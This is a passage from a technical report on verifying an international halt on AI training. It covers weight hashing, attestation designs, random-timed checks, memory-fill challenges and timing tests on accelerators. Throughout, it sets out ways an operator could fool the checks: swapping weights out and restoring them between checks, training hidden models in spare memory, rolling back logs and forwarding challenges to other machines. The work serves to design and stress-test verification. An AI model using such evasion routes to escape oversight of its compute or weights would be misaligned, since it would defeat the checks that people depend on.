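The GPU in Chantasantitam's test machine has 94 GB of memory, so a 1 TB model would need at least 11 of them for the weights alone. Each GPU can hash its own part of the model, and the machines can combine the results into one root hash, as in the hash tree that Spoczynski and Melara describe.

A sensible hash tree would follow the structure of the model rather than the arrangement of the chips. An operator could then move a layer from one GPU to another without changing the root. The verifier would still need a list of which chip holds which part of the model.

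An operator running 1,000 copies of a model on 16 accelerators each might also keep one unaltered copy and use it to answer challenges for all the others. To make this harder, each of the 16,000 accelerators should sign with its own key, and the verifier should challenge them all at the same moment. Ivanov and colleagues faced a similar problem with several GPUs in one computer. They check the most powerful GPU first and keep it under control, so that it cannot compute answers for a slower one.

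### Changes of number format

Operators often change a model's number format for reasons unrelated to training. The number 1, for example, is stored as 0011111110000000 in bfloat16 and as 0011110000000000 in float16, two common 16-bit formats. Because the bits differ, the hashes will not match, even though the value is the same.

In the Ascend-CC experiments, the software had to convert one of the Llama 3 models from bfloat16 to float16 while loading it, because the Ascend 910A cannot work with bfloat16 directly. A hash of the original file would therefore not have matched the accelerator's memory, even though the operator was honest.

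A fixed conversion like this one always gives the same result, so the parties can compute a second baseline in advance. Quantization, which rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, is harder to handle because the result depends on the method and its settings. Chantasantitam and colleagues attest the conversion with a signed record that contains the hash of the original model, the type of operation, the settings and the hash of the result. A verifier could accept the new hash if the operation was on an agreed list.

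The same kind of record covers fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), so the list would have to separate permitted conversions from forbidden training. The boundary is not always clear, because some quantization methods adjust the weights using example data. There may also be too many variants for inspectors to approve one by one. Spoczynski and Melara write that a typical service may need to verify dozens of model variants a day.

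### Small add-on weights

An operator can also change a model's behaviour without touching its original weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave a table of weights W as it is and train two thin tables, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 × 8,192 weights and the thin tables B and A have a width of 16, then B and A together contain 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. The computer can store them separately from W and add their effect as it runs the model. Every hash of W will then match the baseline, even though somebody has trained the model to do something new.

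The remedy is to hash the add-on together with the base model, as *Trusted Model Environment* does. Chantasantitam's definitions also include add-on weights as an optional item when someone modifies a model. Neither measure rules out an undeclared add-on that the operator keeps elsewhere in memory. To rule that out, a verifier would have to account for the rest of the memory.

The parties would also have to decide whether a halt on training forbids new add-ons. A cloud company might serve many customers who each have their own add-on. The parties could put existing add-ons on the baseline list, but a new one would normally mean that somebody had trained it. If the agreement allowed small add-ons, it would need to limit their size and number.

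### Memory errors and false alarms

A verifier cannot tell from a hash alone whether the weights were changed deliberately or by a fault, such as an accidental bit flip. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit faults, but a large system will probably still produce some false alarms. If one check in a million failed because of a fault (an invented rate), hourly checks on 16,000 accelerators would mean 384,000 checks a day and about 140 false alarms a year.

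Spoczynski and Melara suggest verifying critical models on several GPUs to identify faulty hardware. A hash tree can also locate the error in the weights. Trusted code compares the two hashes below the root with the stored tree, follows the one that differs, and repeats this at each level until it reaches a single 1 MB block after 20 steps. It can then compare that block with a clean copy and report how many bits differ, without showing the weights to the verifier. One wrong bit out of eight million looks like a hardware fault, but thousands of differences spread over many blocks would need another explanation.

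After a mismatch, the operator will usually want to reload the clean copy at once to restore service, but reloading erases the evidence. The trusted code should send the verifier a signed record of the mismatch, with the number and positions of the changed bits, before it allows the reload.

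## Weights that are removed and restored between checks

If a verifier hashes a model on Monday and again on Friday and the hashes match, the operator could still have run a different model on Wednesday and restored the original on Thursday. An intact seal would have given evidence about the whole week. This difference is probably the most serious flaw in the analogy between weights and nuclear material.

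### Hash, measurement and seal

A hash gives a yes-or-no answer and is hard to forge, like a seal, but the evidence it provides is closer to that of a new measurement. An inspector who weighs a cylinder of uranium learns what is in it today, and a verifier who hashes the weights learns what is in memory today, only without measurement error. If someone swaps the weights and restores them before the next check, the hash will not reveal it, whereas a seal that has been opened still bears a mark when the inspector returns.

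| | Intact seal | New measurement of nuclear material | Matching hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period it covers | Everything since the inspector attached it | The moment of measurement | The moment when the device read the memory |
| Precision | Yes or no | Within measurement error | Every bit |
| What an operator needs to pass after a removal | A way to open the containment unnoticed | The original material or a convincing substitute | A backup |

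A measurement of plutonium also supports some inference about the past, because the same plutonium cannot be in two places. A measurement of weights does not support the same inference, because weights can be copied. If someone copies all of a 1 TB model to another country, the site still holds 1 TB, and the material balance equation gives zero material unaccounted for.

Computer scientists call this gap the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. An attacker alters the sensors' software to report false readings, then reinstalls the correct software just before the scheduled check. Irregular checks may not help, because the malicious software can watch the channel that carries the request for a check and erase itself when it detects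 a request.

Their formal definition of security is close to the claim that the weights stayed the same throughout. The verifier chooses a starting time t₀ and sends a challenge at a later time. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts its answer even though the memory differed from the expected contents at some moment between those times. Ordinary attestation fails this definition however good its hash is.

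### Swaps, spare memory and copies elsewhere

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three jobs for a verifier: checking the uses of computing power that an operator declares, confirming that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and ruling out hidden data centres. An operator could evade a weight check in ways that roughly correspond to these jobs.

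| What the operator does | Do the declared weights change? | Could a check of them detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces them and later restores them | Yes, for a time | Only during the absence, or through a record of changes |
| Trains a second model in spare memory | No | No |
| Trains a copy on undeclared hardware | No | No |

A server with eight accelerators of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of accelerator memory, so a 1 TB model leaves 536 GB free. At two bytes per weight, that is enough to store a second model with 268 billion weights. Training takes more memory than storage because the computer must also keep an adjustment and some running averages for each weight. By a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per weight, which excludes working data, the free memory would be enough to train about 33 billion weights. The combined free memory of 100 such servers would be enough to train over three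 trillion.

An honest operator also needs free memory to hold users' conversations while the model runs. A verifier therefore can't treat free memory as suspicious in itself, and would have to fill it or account for it some other way. Training would also take computing power away from customers, and this might show up in records of the computation.

A copy on undeclared hardware is even harder to detect, because making it changes nothing at the declared site. The operator could also use the declared model's answers to train another model elsewhere, and no check of the declared weights would reveal this. Checks at the declared site would matter again only if the operator loaded a newly trained model there. If that model replaced the declared weights, the verifier would have a swap to detect, but if it went into spare memory, hashing the declared weights would again show nothing.

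So of the three, only the swap is a problem that better checking of the declared weights can solve.

### How soon the answer must be due

A check can catch a swap only if the operator cannot undo the swap before answering. Suppose the operator keeps the declared 1 TB on another machine, joined to the server by eight links that each carry 50 GB per second. Restoring the weights would take

1,000 GB ÷ (8 × 50 GB/s) = 2.5 seconds,

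so an answer must be due sooner than that. Any advance warning counts against the verifier as well. Three seconds' notice would be enough for the operator to restore everything before the challenge arrived.

Free memory tightens the limit further, because the operator can keep some of the original weights in the server. If the undeclared model takes up 1 TB, the operator could leave 536 GB of the original weights in place and fetch only the other 464 GB to restore them, which takes about 1.2 seconds.

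Any deadline must also give an honest operator time to hash the weights. At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, hashing 1 TB takes about nine minutes, or 35 seconds if sixteen machines share the work. No deadline could then separate an honest operator from a cheat, because the missing weights would arrive faster than the machines could hash them. Spoczynski and Melara's figures imply that hashing on the accelerators would take a third of a second. Anything near that speed would leave a usable margin, but nobody has shown it in practice.

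Sampling shortens the response time of both honest and dishonest servers. A sample of 3,000 blocks of 1 MB is 3 GB, which would cross the same eight links in 7.5 milliseconds, so the verifier would need a deadline of a few milliseconds and a clock close enough to the server to enforce it. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya reports knowing of no demonstration that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

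Slowing the links might be easier. Customers' questions and answers are mostly text and take up little capacity compared with a whole model. If the verifier limited total traffic into the server to 1 GB per second, fetching 464 GB would take nearly eight minutes, and the 35-second hash would become a useful test. The operator would have to accept slow loading after every restart, and the verifier would need to be sure there was no faster connection or local disk.

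### Checks at random times

Even with a good deadline, the verifier has to ask while the weights are away. If challenges arrive at random moments, at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one falls within an absence of T days is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

We can see why by dividing the absence into n short pieces, each with a λT/n chance of containing a check. The chance that no piece contains a check is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the pieces get shorter.

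With one check a day on average, a six-hour absence has T = 0.25, and the verifier catches it 22% of the time. Thirty such absences add up to 7.5 days, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − e^(−7.5), or 99.9%. That chance depends only on the total time the weights are absent, so the operator gains nothing by splitting a long absence into several short ones.

| Total time away | Chance of detection at one check a day | Checks a day needed for 95% |
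|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.07% | About 4,300 |
| 1 hour | 4% | 72 |
| 6 hours | 22% | 12 |
| 3 days | 95% | 1 |
| 7.5 days | 99.9% | 0.4 |

These figures assume that the operator cannot use past checks to predict the next one. If the verifier made exactly one check every day, at a random hour, the operator could wait for that day's check, then remove the weights and restore them by midnight without being caught. Under the formula, a check at nine in the morning does not change the chance of another at ten.

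If each hash takes nine minutes and the service has to stop meanwhile, twelve checks a day use about 8% of the server's time, and 72 use 45%. Catching a one-minute absence this way is not feasible unless hashing gets much faster.

By the same arithmetic, an operator whose declared weights were absent for a total of three days during a year of daily checks would still have a 5% chance of passing every check. If every hash matched that year, a verifier could therefore be fairly confident that the weights had been absent for less than about three days in total, but could not rule out that they had been absent for a few afternoons.

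Whether removing the weights for a few afternoons matters depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues concentrate on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months. Nobody could keep declared weights out of memory for that long and expect to pass daily random checks. But someone who wanted to use a secret model once, say to plan a cyberattack, might need it for only an hour and would have a 96% chance of escaping detection.

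Cankaya argues that verification between states does not need to stop every violation, because a state trying to cheat in secret fails if the verifier catches it once. In this model, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At a 22% chance of detection per absence, an operator who kept making six-hour swaps would complete three or four on average before the verifier caught one. This probably deters an operator who needs hundreds of swaps, but it does little to deter one who needs a single swap unless the penalty is several times the gain.

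### Measurements a device makes by itself

The verifier could also have the device check itself between visits. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe such a system for small embedded devices. At scheduled times the device hashes its memory and writes a record

M_t = ⟨ t, h(mem_t), MAC(t, h(mem_t)) ⟩

where MAC is a message authentication code, a tag made with the device's secret key. The verifier collects the records later and checks each hash and tag. A device that measured itself every hour and handed over its records every 30 days would produce 720 of them, about 52 kB in all if it used 32-byte hashes and tags.

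The device can keep the records in ordinary, unprotected memory. Malicious software could delete or reorder them but couldn't forge them, and a missing record is a warning sign. Collection is fast because the device only sends what it has already computed. In one test on 10 MB of memory, collection took 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 285.6 milliseconds for a measurement on demand.

ERASMUS must protect three things from the attacker: the secret key, the code that makes the measurement, and a clock that software cannot change. An attacker who could turn the clock back could run other software, remove it, and then have the device make a clean measurement for a time that had already passed. In the published version, the verifier and the device share one key, so the verifier could forge records too. Two rival states would probably want the public-key variant that Carpent and colleagues mention,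 in which only the device can sign.

Self-measurement records the device's state only at intervals, like a surveillance camera that takes still pictures. If the device measures itself every hour, a 30-minute absence has an even chance of being caught when the operator doesn't know the schedule, and no chance when the operator knows it and plans around it. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key and keeps hidden, with a lower and an upper limit on their length. If the limits were 10 and 110 minutes, the device would always catch an absence of more than 110 minutes, but an operator who noticed a measurement could remove the weights for the next ten minutes without being caught.

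An operator may also have a good reason to interrupt a measurement, since measuring competes with the device's real work. But if the system accepts interruptions, malicious software can interrupt every measurement or claim that all of them failed. Carpent and colleagues leave this problem to policy, and a verifier would face the same decision as with a camera that fails too often.

Measuring more often does not close the gaps completely. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show this with a small processor that needs 3.6 million clock cycles to check 4 kB of memory. If malicious software could arrive, do its work and erase itself within one million cycles, the device would have to start a new check after less than a million cycles of normal work. It could then spend at most

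1 ÷ (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%

of its time on its actual job, and faster malicious software would reduce that share further.

### Recording the last change

RATA, the design that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose instead, comes closer to a seal. It adds a small circuit that records when somebody last changed the memory. The version with a clock works like this:

1. The circuit watches the electrical signals that every write to memory produces, whether the write comes from the processor or from another component with direct access.
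2. If a write falls within the protected range, the circuit stores the current time in a field that software can read but not change. Any attempt to write to that field resets the device.
3. When a challenge arrives, the device computes its authenticated answer over the whole range, including the time field.
4. The verifier checks that the contents are correct and that the recorded time is earlier than the start of the period in question.

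Restoring the original contents does not help the attacker, because restoring them is also a write. The memory would hold exactly what the verifier expects, but the time field would show a change on Thursday night. Restarting the device also updates the field, so an attacker cannot avoid detection by switching off the power and reprogramming the memory through a cable.

Many small devices have no reliable clock, so RATA also has a version without one. After a change, the circuit waits for the next genuine challenge from the verifier and stores it in the field. Later answers contain the same challenge until the memory changes again. The verifier looks up when it sent that challenge and knows that nothing has changed since it got the answer to it. The verifier can therefore tell whether the memory changed, but not exactly when. This works only if every challenge is unique and the device can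 confirm that it came from the verifier. Otherwise an attacker could make a change and then replay an earlier challenge to put the old value back in the field.

On a prototype based on a Texas Instruments microcontroller, RATA's extra circuitry added only 1.4% to the basic hardware in the version with a clock and at most 4.8% in the version without one. RATA can also make later checks faster, because once the verifier has checked the full contents, the device only needs to report the 32-byte field until something changes. Reporting the field took about a tenth as long as checking 4 kB. For a 1 TB model, this would save several minutes per check.

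The design also helps when the verifier checks many devices at once. For each device, the verifier learns that the memory stayed the same from its last change to the latest challenge. If three racks last changed on Monday at noon, Monday evening and Tuesday at noon, and the verifier challenged them all on Friday morning, then all three held the right contents from Tuesday noon to Friday morning. The operator could not have moved one good copy from rack to rack during that time to answer for the others.

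Weights might suit this kind of record well because inference reads them but never writes to them. Any write to their part of memory after loading would therefore need an explanation. The accelerator constantly writes to other parts of its memory, so the circuit would have to distinguish those writes from writes to the weights.

A harder problem is that an accelerator can multiply by numbers from anywhere in its memory. RATA's processor can run programs only from the memory range that the circuit watches, so proof that this range never changed is also proof that no other program ran. A write record on an accelerator's declared weights would show that they stayed in place, but the accelerator could still have used a second model from elsewhere in memory.

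RATA's security also assumes that the hardware works as specified and that nobody carries out invasive physical attacks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon tested it on a class of device with about 64 kB of memory, some 16 million times less than the weights of a 1 TB model. Watching for writes does not take longer when the memory is bigger, so the difference in size matters less than it might seem. However, an accelerator's manufacturer would have to build the circuit into the chip, and the verifier would have to trust that manufacturer.

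### Old records presented as current

A log of changes has to survive a power cut, and the operator owns most of the storage that can do this. The operator could try to replace this week's log with last week's instead of restoring the weights.

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains why trusted execution environments do not prevent this. While the protected system is running, it can keep a hash of the disk's contents in memory and detect any change. A crash clears that memory, so an attacker can then restore an older version of the disk with its matching integrity data and restart the system. The restarted system cannot distinguish this from a harmless crash. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) also points out that the protection applies only while the program is running.

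The usual remedy is a trusted counter that can only increase. Each time the device saves its log, it raises the counter by one and writes the new value into the saved copy. If the counter stands at 41, the device rejects a log marked 38 as out of date, even if its signature is genuine.

Parno, Lorch and colleagues call this technique fragile in *Memoir*. If the power fails after the counter rises to 42 but before the device saves the matching log, the newest log on disk is still marked 41. The device will reject that log and can never continue. For a verifier, an ordinary power cut at the wrong moment would destroy the record, and an operator could cause one on purpose.

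Memoir therefore replaces the counter with a hash chain of everything the protected program has done:

S_n = h(S_(n−1) ‖ r_n)

Here r_n is the latest request and S_n is the new summary, which the device keeps in a small protected memory that retains data without power. The computer saves the previous state and the request to disk before the program handles the request. After a crash, the program accepts the previous state only together with that same request, because any other request would give a different summary. It then repeats the step and recovers the lost state. This is safe only if the program always produces the same result from the same input.

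In a log of weights, each request could be to load a model, recorded with the model's hash. To hide Wednesday's load, an operator would have to present a log without it, and that log would no longer match the summary.

Parno and colleagues had to work around slow security chips. The standard for those chips required a counter to accept only one increase every five seconds, and manufacturers expected the protected memory to last about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, the memory would wear out in less than 28 hours. A faster version of Memoir writes to it only twice each time the computer starts, but needs a backup power supply to save the summary before a shutdown. These limits would matter little for weights, because 100,000 writes would last 27 years at ten loads a day.

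Another, simpler defence is for the verifier to keep its own copy of the latest summary. An operator could then restore only a log at least as new as the verifier's last contact with the device.

Preventing rollback protects the record but does not directly protect the weights. A counter attached to the weights would achieve little, because the restored weights are not an outdated version but the one the verifier wants to find. The counter or chain has to belong to the device that detects changes, and it cannot reveal a change that the device missed.

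Chu and colleagues distinguish detecting a rollback from recovering after one. A system that only detects rollbacks stops when it finds old data, so the attack causes an outage. Their system recovers by copying disk writes to other machines and restoring lost data from there. This slowed most of the workloads they tried by no more than 19%. A verifier could probably accept detection alone, provided the agreement says what happens after an outage. Strackx and Piessens, in *Ariadne*, likewise accept that after a crash a protected program may either recover its last saved state or stop when it finds tampering.

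### What the verifier must trust

| Design | What it adds | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Carpent and colleagues | A history of past measurements | The secret key, the measuring code and the clock |
| De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon | A record of the last change | The circuit, the key, and either a clock or authenticated challenges |
| Parno and colleagues | Proof that a saved state is current | The protected program, the layer that isolates it and a small protected memory |
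| Chu and colleagues | Recovery of the current disk | The hardware maker and the copies on other machines |

All four designs address attackers who work mainly through software. RATA, Memoir and Rollbaccine explicitly exclude physical attacks on the hardware, and ERASMUS relies on a clock that is protected only against non-physical tampering. Under an AI agreement, the party being inspected owns the building and has plenty of time to open the machines. Cankaya concludes from this that rival states should not rely on chips that both would have to trust, and proposes guards, inspections and redundant monitoring devices instead.

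It might still be worth combining the designs. Dhar and colleagues' firmware already keeps the accelerator's memory locked while a model is loaded. It could also count how often it unlocks the memory, store the count where the operator can't reset it, and use a unique key to sign the count together with each hash. If the count was 41 on two visits and the hashes matched, nobody had unlocked the memory in between. This would be a fair digital equivalent of a seal, with the key identifying it and the count recording each opening. It would be only as reliable as the firmware and the chip, and it would cover only the memory behind the lock.

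### Copying and certified deletion

An agreement might also require an operator to delete other versions of a model, such as a more capable one finished before the halt. The operator cannot prove that it has done so. It can wipe a disk in front of inspectors, but another disk with the same contents may exist, and the wiped disk does not show how many copies were made.

This is a property of ordinary, or classical, data. Quantum data behave differently, because the laws of quantum mechanics do not allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) to design a message whose recipient can prove that it has destroyed it unread. In outline:

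1. The sender encodes random bits in a series of particles. Each particle is prepared in one of two ways, and the sender keeps secret which one. Some of the particles hold bits that conceal the message, and the others serve as checks.
2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way that suits the checks, and sends back the results.
3. The sender compares the results for the check particles with its own notes.
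4. If they agree, the recipient has almost certainly measured the message particles in the same way, which destroys the information in them. Learning the secret key later will not bring it back.

A recipient who measured all the particles in the way that preserves the message would get a random result for each check, so the chance of passing all 20 checks would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A practical version must tolerate some errors, so it needs more particles for the same assurance.

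The method does not work for an operator's own weights. It gives assurance about a recipient who has never read the message, but the operator trained the model and had the weights as classical data from the start, so it could have copied them before anyone encoded them in particles. Today's accelerators also calculate with classical bits, so anyone who wanted to run the model would first have to decode the weights, and could then copy them.

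## Filling and challenging memory to rule out hidden data

An operator might be able to prove that a particular machine holds no copy of a model, even though it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. If the verifier fills all of the machine's fixed memory with data it chose, then confirms that the data are still there, the machine has no room for anything else. This test could reveal a second model in spare memory, which a hash of the declared weights cannot do.

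### Proofs of secure erasure

The idea comes from work on small embedded devices such as sensors. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to clear malicious software from a device without having to find it first. Their basic protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device can store, and the device writes them over everything in its memory.
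2. The device reads the bits back and returns them.
3. If they match, the verifier sends the program that the device should run.
4. The device confirms that the program has arrived, with a checksum if the connection is unreliable.

A device that kept some malware would have to leave out some of the random bits and guess them in step 2. Regardless of its computing power, its chance of guessing all k missing bits is 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 bits.

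The fill has to be truly random. In an earlier scheme, the device generated its own fill from a short seed, so a compromised device could store only the seed and recompute the rest when challenged. Attackers also defeated some earlier tests by compressing the legitimate program and hiding their own code in the space they saved.

The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory there is, that the attacker changes only software, and that a small read-only memory holds the routines that write and return the bits. It also assumes that the device gets no outside help during the test. This is hard to ensure in a data centre, where fast links connect each server to many others that could store the fill for it.

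According to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), secure erasure protects the previous owner's data when a device changes hands and assures the new owner that no malware remains. Under an AI agreement, the operator would keep the machine, but the verifier would want the same assurance as a new owner.

### Wiping an accelerator server

Returning every bit would be slow for a large machine, so the verifier can ask for random parts of the fill under a deadline. Cankaya calls this a memory challenge. For the server in the earlier example, with 1,536 GB of accelerator memory and a 1 TB model, a full wipe might go like this:

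1. The operator stops sending new questions to the server and lets the current conversations finish.
2. The two sides disconnect the server from everything except one link that the verifier can watch.
3. The verifier sends random data until the accelerators' memory, the main processor's memory and any disks are full.
4. The verifier asks for blocks at random positions and times each answer.
5. If the answers are correct and prompt, the operator reinstalls the operating system and reloads the declared model over the watched link.
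6. The verifier checks the model's hash, and the server goes back into service.

Even a small hidden file would be easy to detect. An add-on with 0.4% as many weights as a 1 TB model would take up about 4 GB, or 0.26% of the accelerators' memory. By the sampling formula for hashes, about 1,150 random requests would give a 95% chance of hitting a part of the fill that the add-on had displaced.

The fill also avoids the secrecy problem that arises when a verifier samples weights. The verifier generated the random data, so the operator can return whole blocks of it without revealing anything about the model.

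Filling the memory takes much longer than challenging it. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes for all the volatile memory in a pod, a self-contained group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. This seems about right, since 256 accelerators with 192 GB each hold 49 TB, which a 50 GB per second link would fill in about 16 minutes. Filling solid-state drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe once a week would take up 0.3% of the pod's running time, while a six-hour wipe that included the drives would take up 3.6%.

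### Leaving room for conversations

A server's memory cannot stay full while it answers customers, because inference needs working memory. The verifier could instead leave random data in part of the memory permanently and let the operator use the rest. The two sides would have to agree on how to divide the 536 GB that the declared weights leave free.

| Working memory | Random fill | Second model that would fit, at 2 bytes per weight | Model the operator could train, at 16 bytes per weight |
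|---|---|---|---|
| 536 GB | None | 268 billion weights | 33 billion weights |
| 300 GB | 236 GB | 150 billion weights | 19 billion weights |
| 100 GB | 436 GB | 50 billion weights | 6 billion weights |

A larger fill leaves less room for a hidden model, but it also limits the server to fewer or shorter conversations at once. Even the fill in the last row leaves room for a useful model, so a permanent fill would limit hidden work between full wipes but not rule it out.

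Counting the declared weights as part of the fill creates another difficulty, because they may be compressible. If the operator could losslessly compress the 1 TB model by 20%, it would free 200 GB and could still decompress any block the verifier requested. The verifier might set a deadline too short for decompression, or count the 200 GB as free memory. A full wipe also overwrites the weights, so it avoids the problem for as long as the wipe lasts.

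### Why the answers need a deadline

Without a deadline, the operator could keep the random fill on another server and fetch each block when the verifier asked for it. The figures that Cankaya collects show how little extra time this would take:

| Where the requested data are | Time for one read |
|---|---|
| The server's own main memory | About 100 nanoseconds (70 to 200) |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | About 1 to 2 microseconds |
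| A very fast solid-state drive | About 3 microseconds |

The verifier therefore has to detect an extra delay of roughly one microsecond. On a well-tuned connection, 99.9% of readings fall within 80 nanoseconds of one another, so Cankaya expects the extra delay to be about ten times the timing variation.

The timer's distance from the machine matters less than variation in the delay between them. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through fibre, so placing the timer 100 metres away would add a microsecond to the round trip. The verifier could subtract that constant delay, but not the changing delays that arise when data queue at a network switch. In an earlier scheme for mobile phones, the SIM card was the preferred place for the timer for a similar reason. In a data centre, the timer would probably have to be at the server's network port, and Cankaya suggests one for each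 group of accelerators that share the fastest links. If the verifier cannot use the timing to tell two machines' memories apart, it has to treat them as one machine and wipe them together.

The verifier could avoid such fine timing by setting a long calculation in which each read depends on the result of the previous one. A million reads would take 0.1 seconds from local memory but 1.5 seconds if each had to cross the network, a difference almost any clock could measure. However, the operator could forward the whole calculation to another server that held the fill in its own memory, which would also finish in 0.1 seconds, plus a few microseconds for forwarding. A long calculation therefore shows that some fast machine holds the data close to its processor, but it doesn't show which machine.

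### A test on an H100

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, placed 60 GB of random data in the memory of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and sent it challenges containing fresh nonces. To answer, the GPU had to run a long hash calculation designed to require many unpredictable reads from the data. Over 550 measurements, answers came more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the data were in the GPU's own memory than when in the host computer's main memory.

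The team also ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit alongside the 60 GB of random data, so part of that data spilled into the host's memory and the answers became visibly slower. An operator who tried to run a large hidden model would likewise have to either fail the challenge or run the model much more slowly.

For a permitted model that does fit, the test used memory but few other resources. In a ten-minute trial with challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, the team found a negligible effect on power use and on the number of tokens the model produced per second. Continuous puzzles that kept the GPU busy slowed the model noticeably.

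The way the intervals between challenges are chosen gives the operator a small advantage. Monfared and colleagues drew each interval uniformly from between zero and 120 seconds, with an average of one minute. An operator who moved the fill out just after one challenge and put it back ten seconds later would have a 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%, chance of being challenged while it was out. With fully random challenges at the same average rate, the chance would be about 15%. The team saw no practical advantage in fully random timing, but it would help against an operator who acts straight after each challenge.

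A more serious limitation is that the test allows the operator to send the calculation to another GPU of the same model. The team proposes detecting a different model by its characteristic rounding errors, but two H100s would produce the same errors. In a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs, the operator would have many to choose from. The team also leaves choosing thresholds and measuring error rates to later research.

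### MULTIPASS: amplifying a tiny delay

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, tried to detect something far smaller than a hidden model, a single malicious instruction on a small ARM computer board. Their algorithm, MULTIPASS, reads every word of a memory in an unpredictable order and updates a running result:

result ← (result × x + (v ⊕ s)) mod p

Here v is the word in memory, x is a random number from the verifier, s is a coefficient that the device computes from other random numbers, and p is a prime. The symbol ⊕ means that the device combines v and s bit by bit. Each result depends on the one before, so the device cannot speed up the work by splitting it. Malware in the checked memory has displaced a word that the calculation needs, so it must fetch that word from slower memory on each pass, and the delays add up.

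In the main test, the board made 500 passes over 192 KB of fast on-chip memory. An honest run took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds over 50 runs. The simulated attacker moved one word per pass.

| Where the attacker kept the word | Delay over 500 passes | Delay per pass | Delay in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | About 4,000 microseconds | 8 microseconds | 22 |
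| Memory-mapped input/output space | About 1,000 microseconds | 2 microseconds | 5 |

Doku and Dinda tried three statistical rules for classifying each run. None of them missed an attack. One rule flagged 9% of the honest runs in the input/output test, and there were no other false alarms. With 50 runs of each kind, a rule that made no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%.

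The evidence for larger memories is weaker. A single pass over the board's 4 GB of main memory took about 28 minutes, and an attack that used a storage card added about 3.6 seconds. The difference was significant in a t-test, which compares averages (p = 0.0004), but not in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions (p = 0.097). That result is weak for such a large delay, which suggests that the team made very few full runs. At the same speed, one pass over 1 TB would take nearly five days. An accelerator's memory is much faster, but MULTIPASS reads one word at a time by design, so it cannot use most of that speed.

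MULTIPASS also needs conditions that an AI verifier would struggle to enforce. The verifier must physically hold the device and connect a trusted timer to it over a link whose delay varies little. The processor must run at a fixed speed with its peripherals silenced, and the attacker must be unable to change the hardware. The 4,000-microsecond delay is only 0.04% of the running time, so an operator who could run the processor 0.05% faster would hide it. However, an AI verifier has an easier target, because a hidden model takes up gigabytes and would displace far more of the fill than one instruction.

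### Wiping a whole data centre

The wipe also has to cover every connected device at once. If a verifier wiped one disk and then the next, an attacker could move data between them, as Amodo Design explains in *Memory Wipes*. The same applies to the trays of a larger machine, where the verifier may not be able to see traffic between trays. On a single device, Amodo's solution is to label all the memory and disk space in advance and then request data from random places in both.

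Some memory has to be excluded from the wipe, for example because it holds drivers or keys. Amodo has estimated how much of this memory NVIDIA's GB200 system has. A few megabytes would be far too small for a large model, but they could hold a program that fetched one later. Cankaya describes Amodo's initial wiping experiments as early-stage.

Solid-state drives could hide much more because they contain spare storage cells that a computer cannot normally address. Spare cells equal to 7% of a 30 TB drive would hold 2.1 TB, enough for two copies of a 1 TB model. An operator would need to alter the drive's internal software to use these cells. Cankaya lists this leftover capacity as an open problem, and a verifier might prefer servers without local drives.

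A method called computational accounting comes closest to testing whole servers. An auditor on the network fills the main memory, the accelerators' memory and the processors' caches with data, then asks the server to return the data at random positions before a deadline. Cankaya lists the method as due for publication soon, and there appear to be no published measurements yet.

Cankaya found no demonstration that response times can tell two servers' memories apart. The H100 test does not provide one, because it compared two memories inside one machine. Cankaya also calls for measurements of different memories' response times with the timer at the server's port, behind several switches, or inside the server. Until someone makes those measurements, the tenfold margin between the extra delay and the timing variation is a calculation from component speeds.

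Disconnecting the servers from one another would remove the need for microsecond timing, but somebody would have to inspect the cables. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, an online post, asks whether GPU owners could use cryptography to prove that they do little besides a permitted computation, but doubts that the question is well motivated. It suggests putting the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland and having an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. If both governments accepted this arrangement, it would be simpler, though wiping each GPU would still help the technicians make sure that it held nothing else when they started.

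## Logs, network taps and recomputation

Memory tests show what a machine holds during the test. To find out which model a server ran earlier, a verifier needs a record that was made at the time and that the operator could not have altered since. In a nuclear store, cameras provide this record. The closest digital equivalents are logs of the weights in a chip's memory and recordings of the data entering and leaving a group of servers.

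### Weight snapshots and workload declarations

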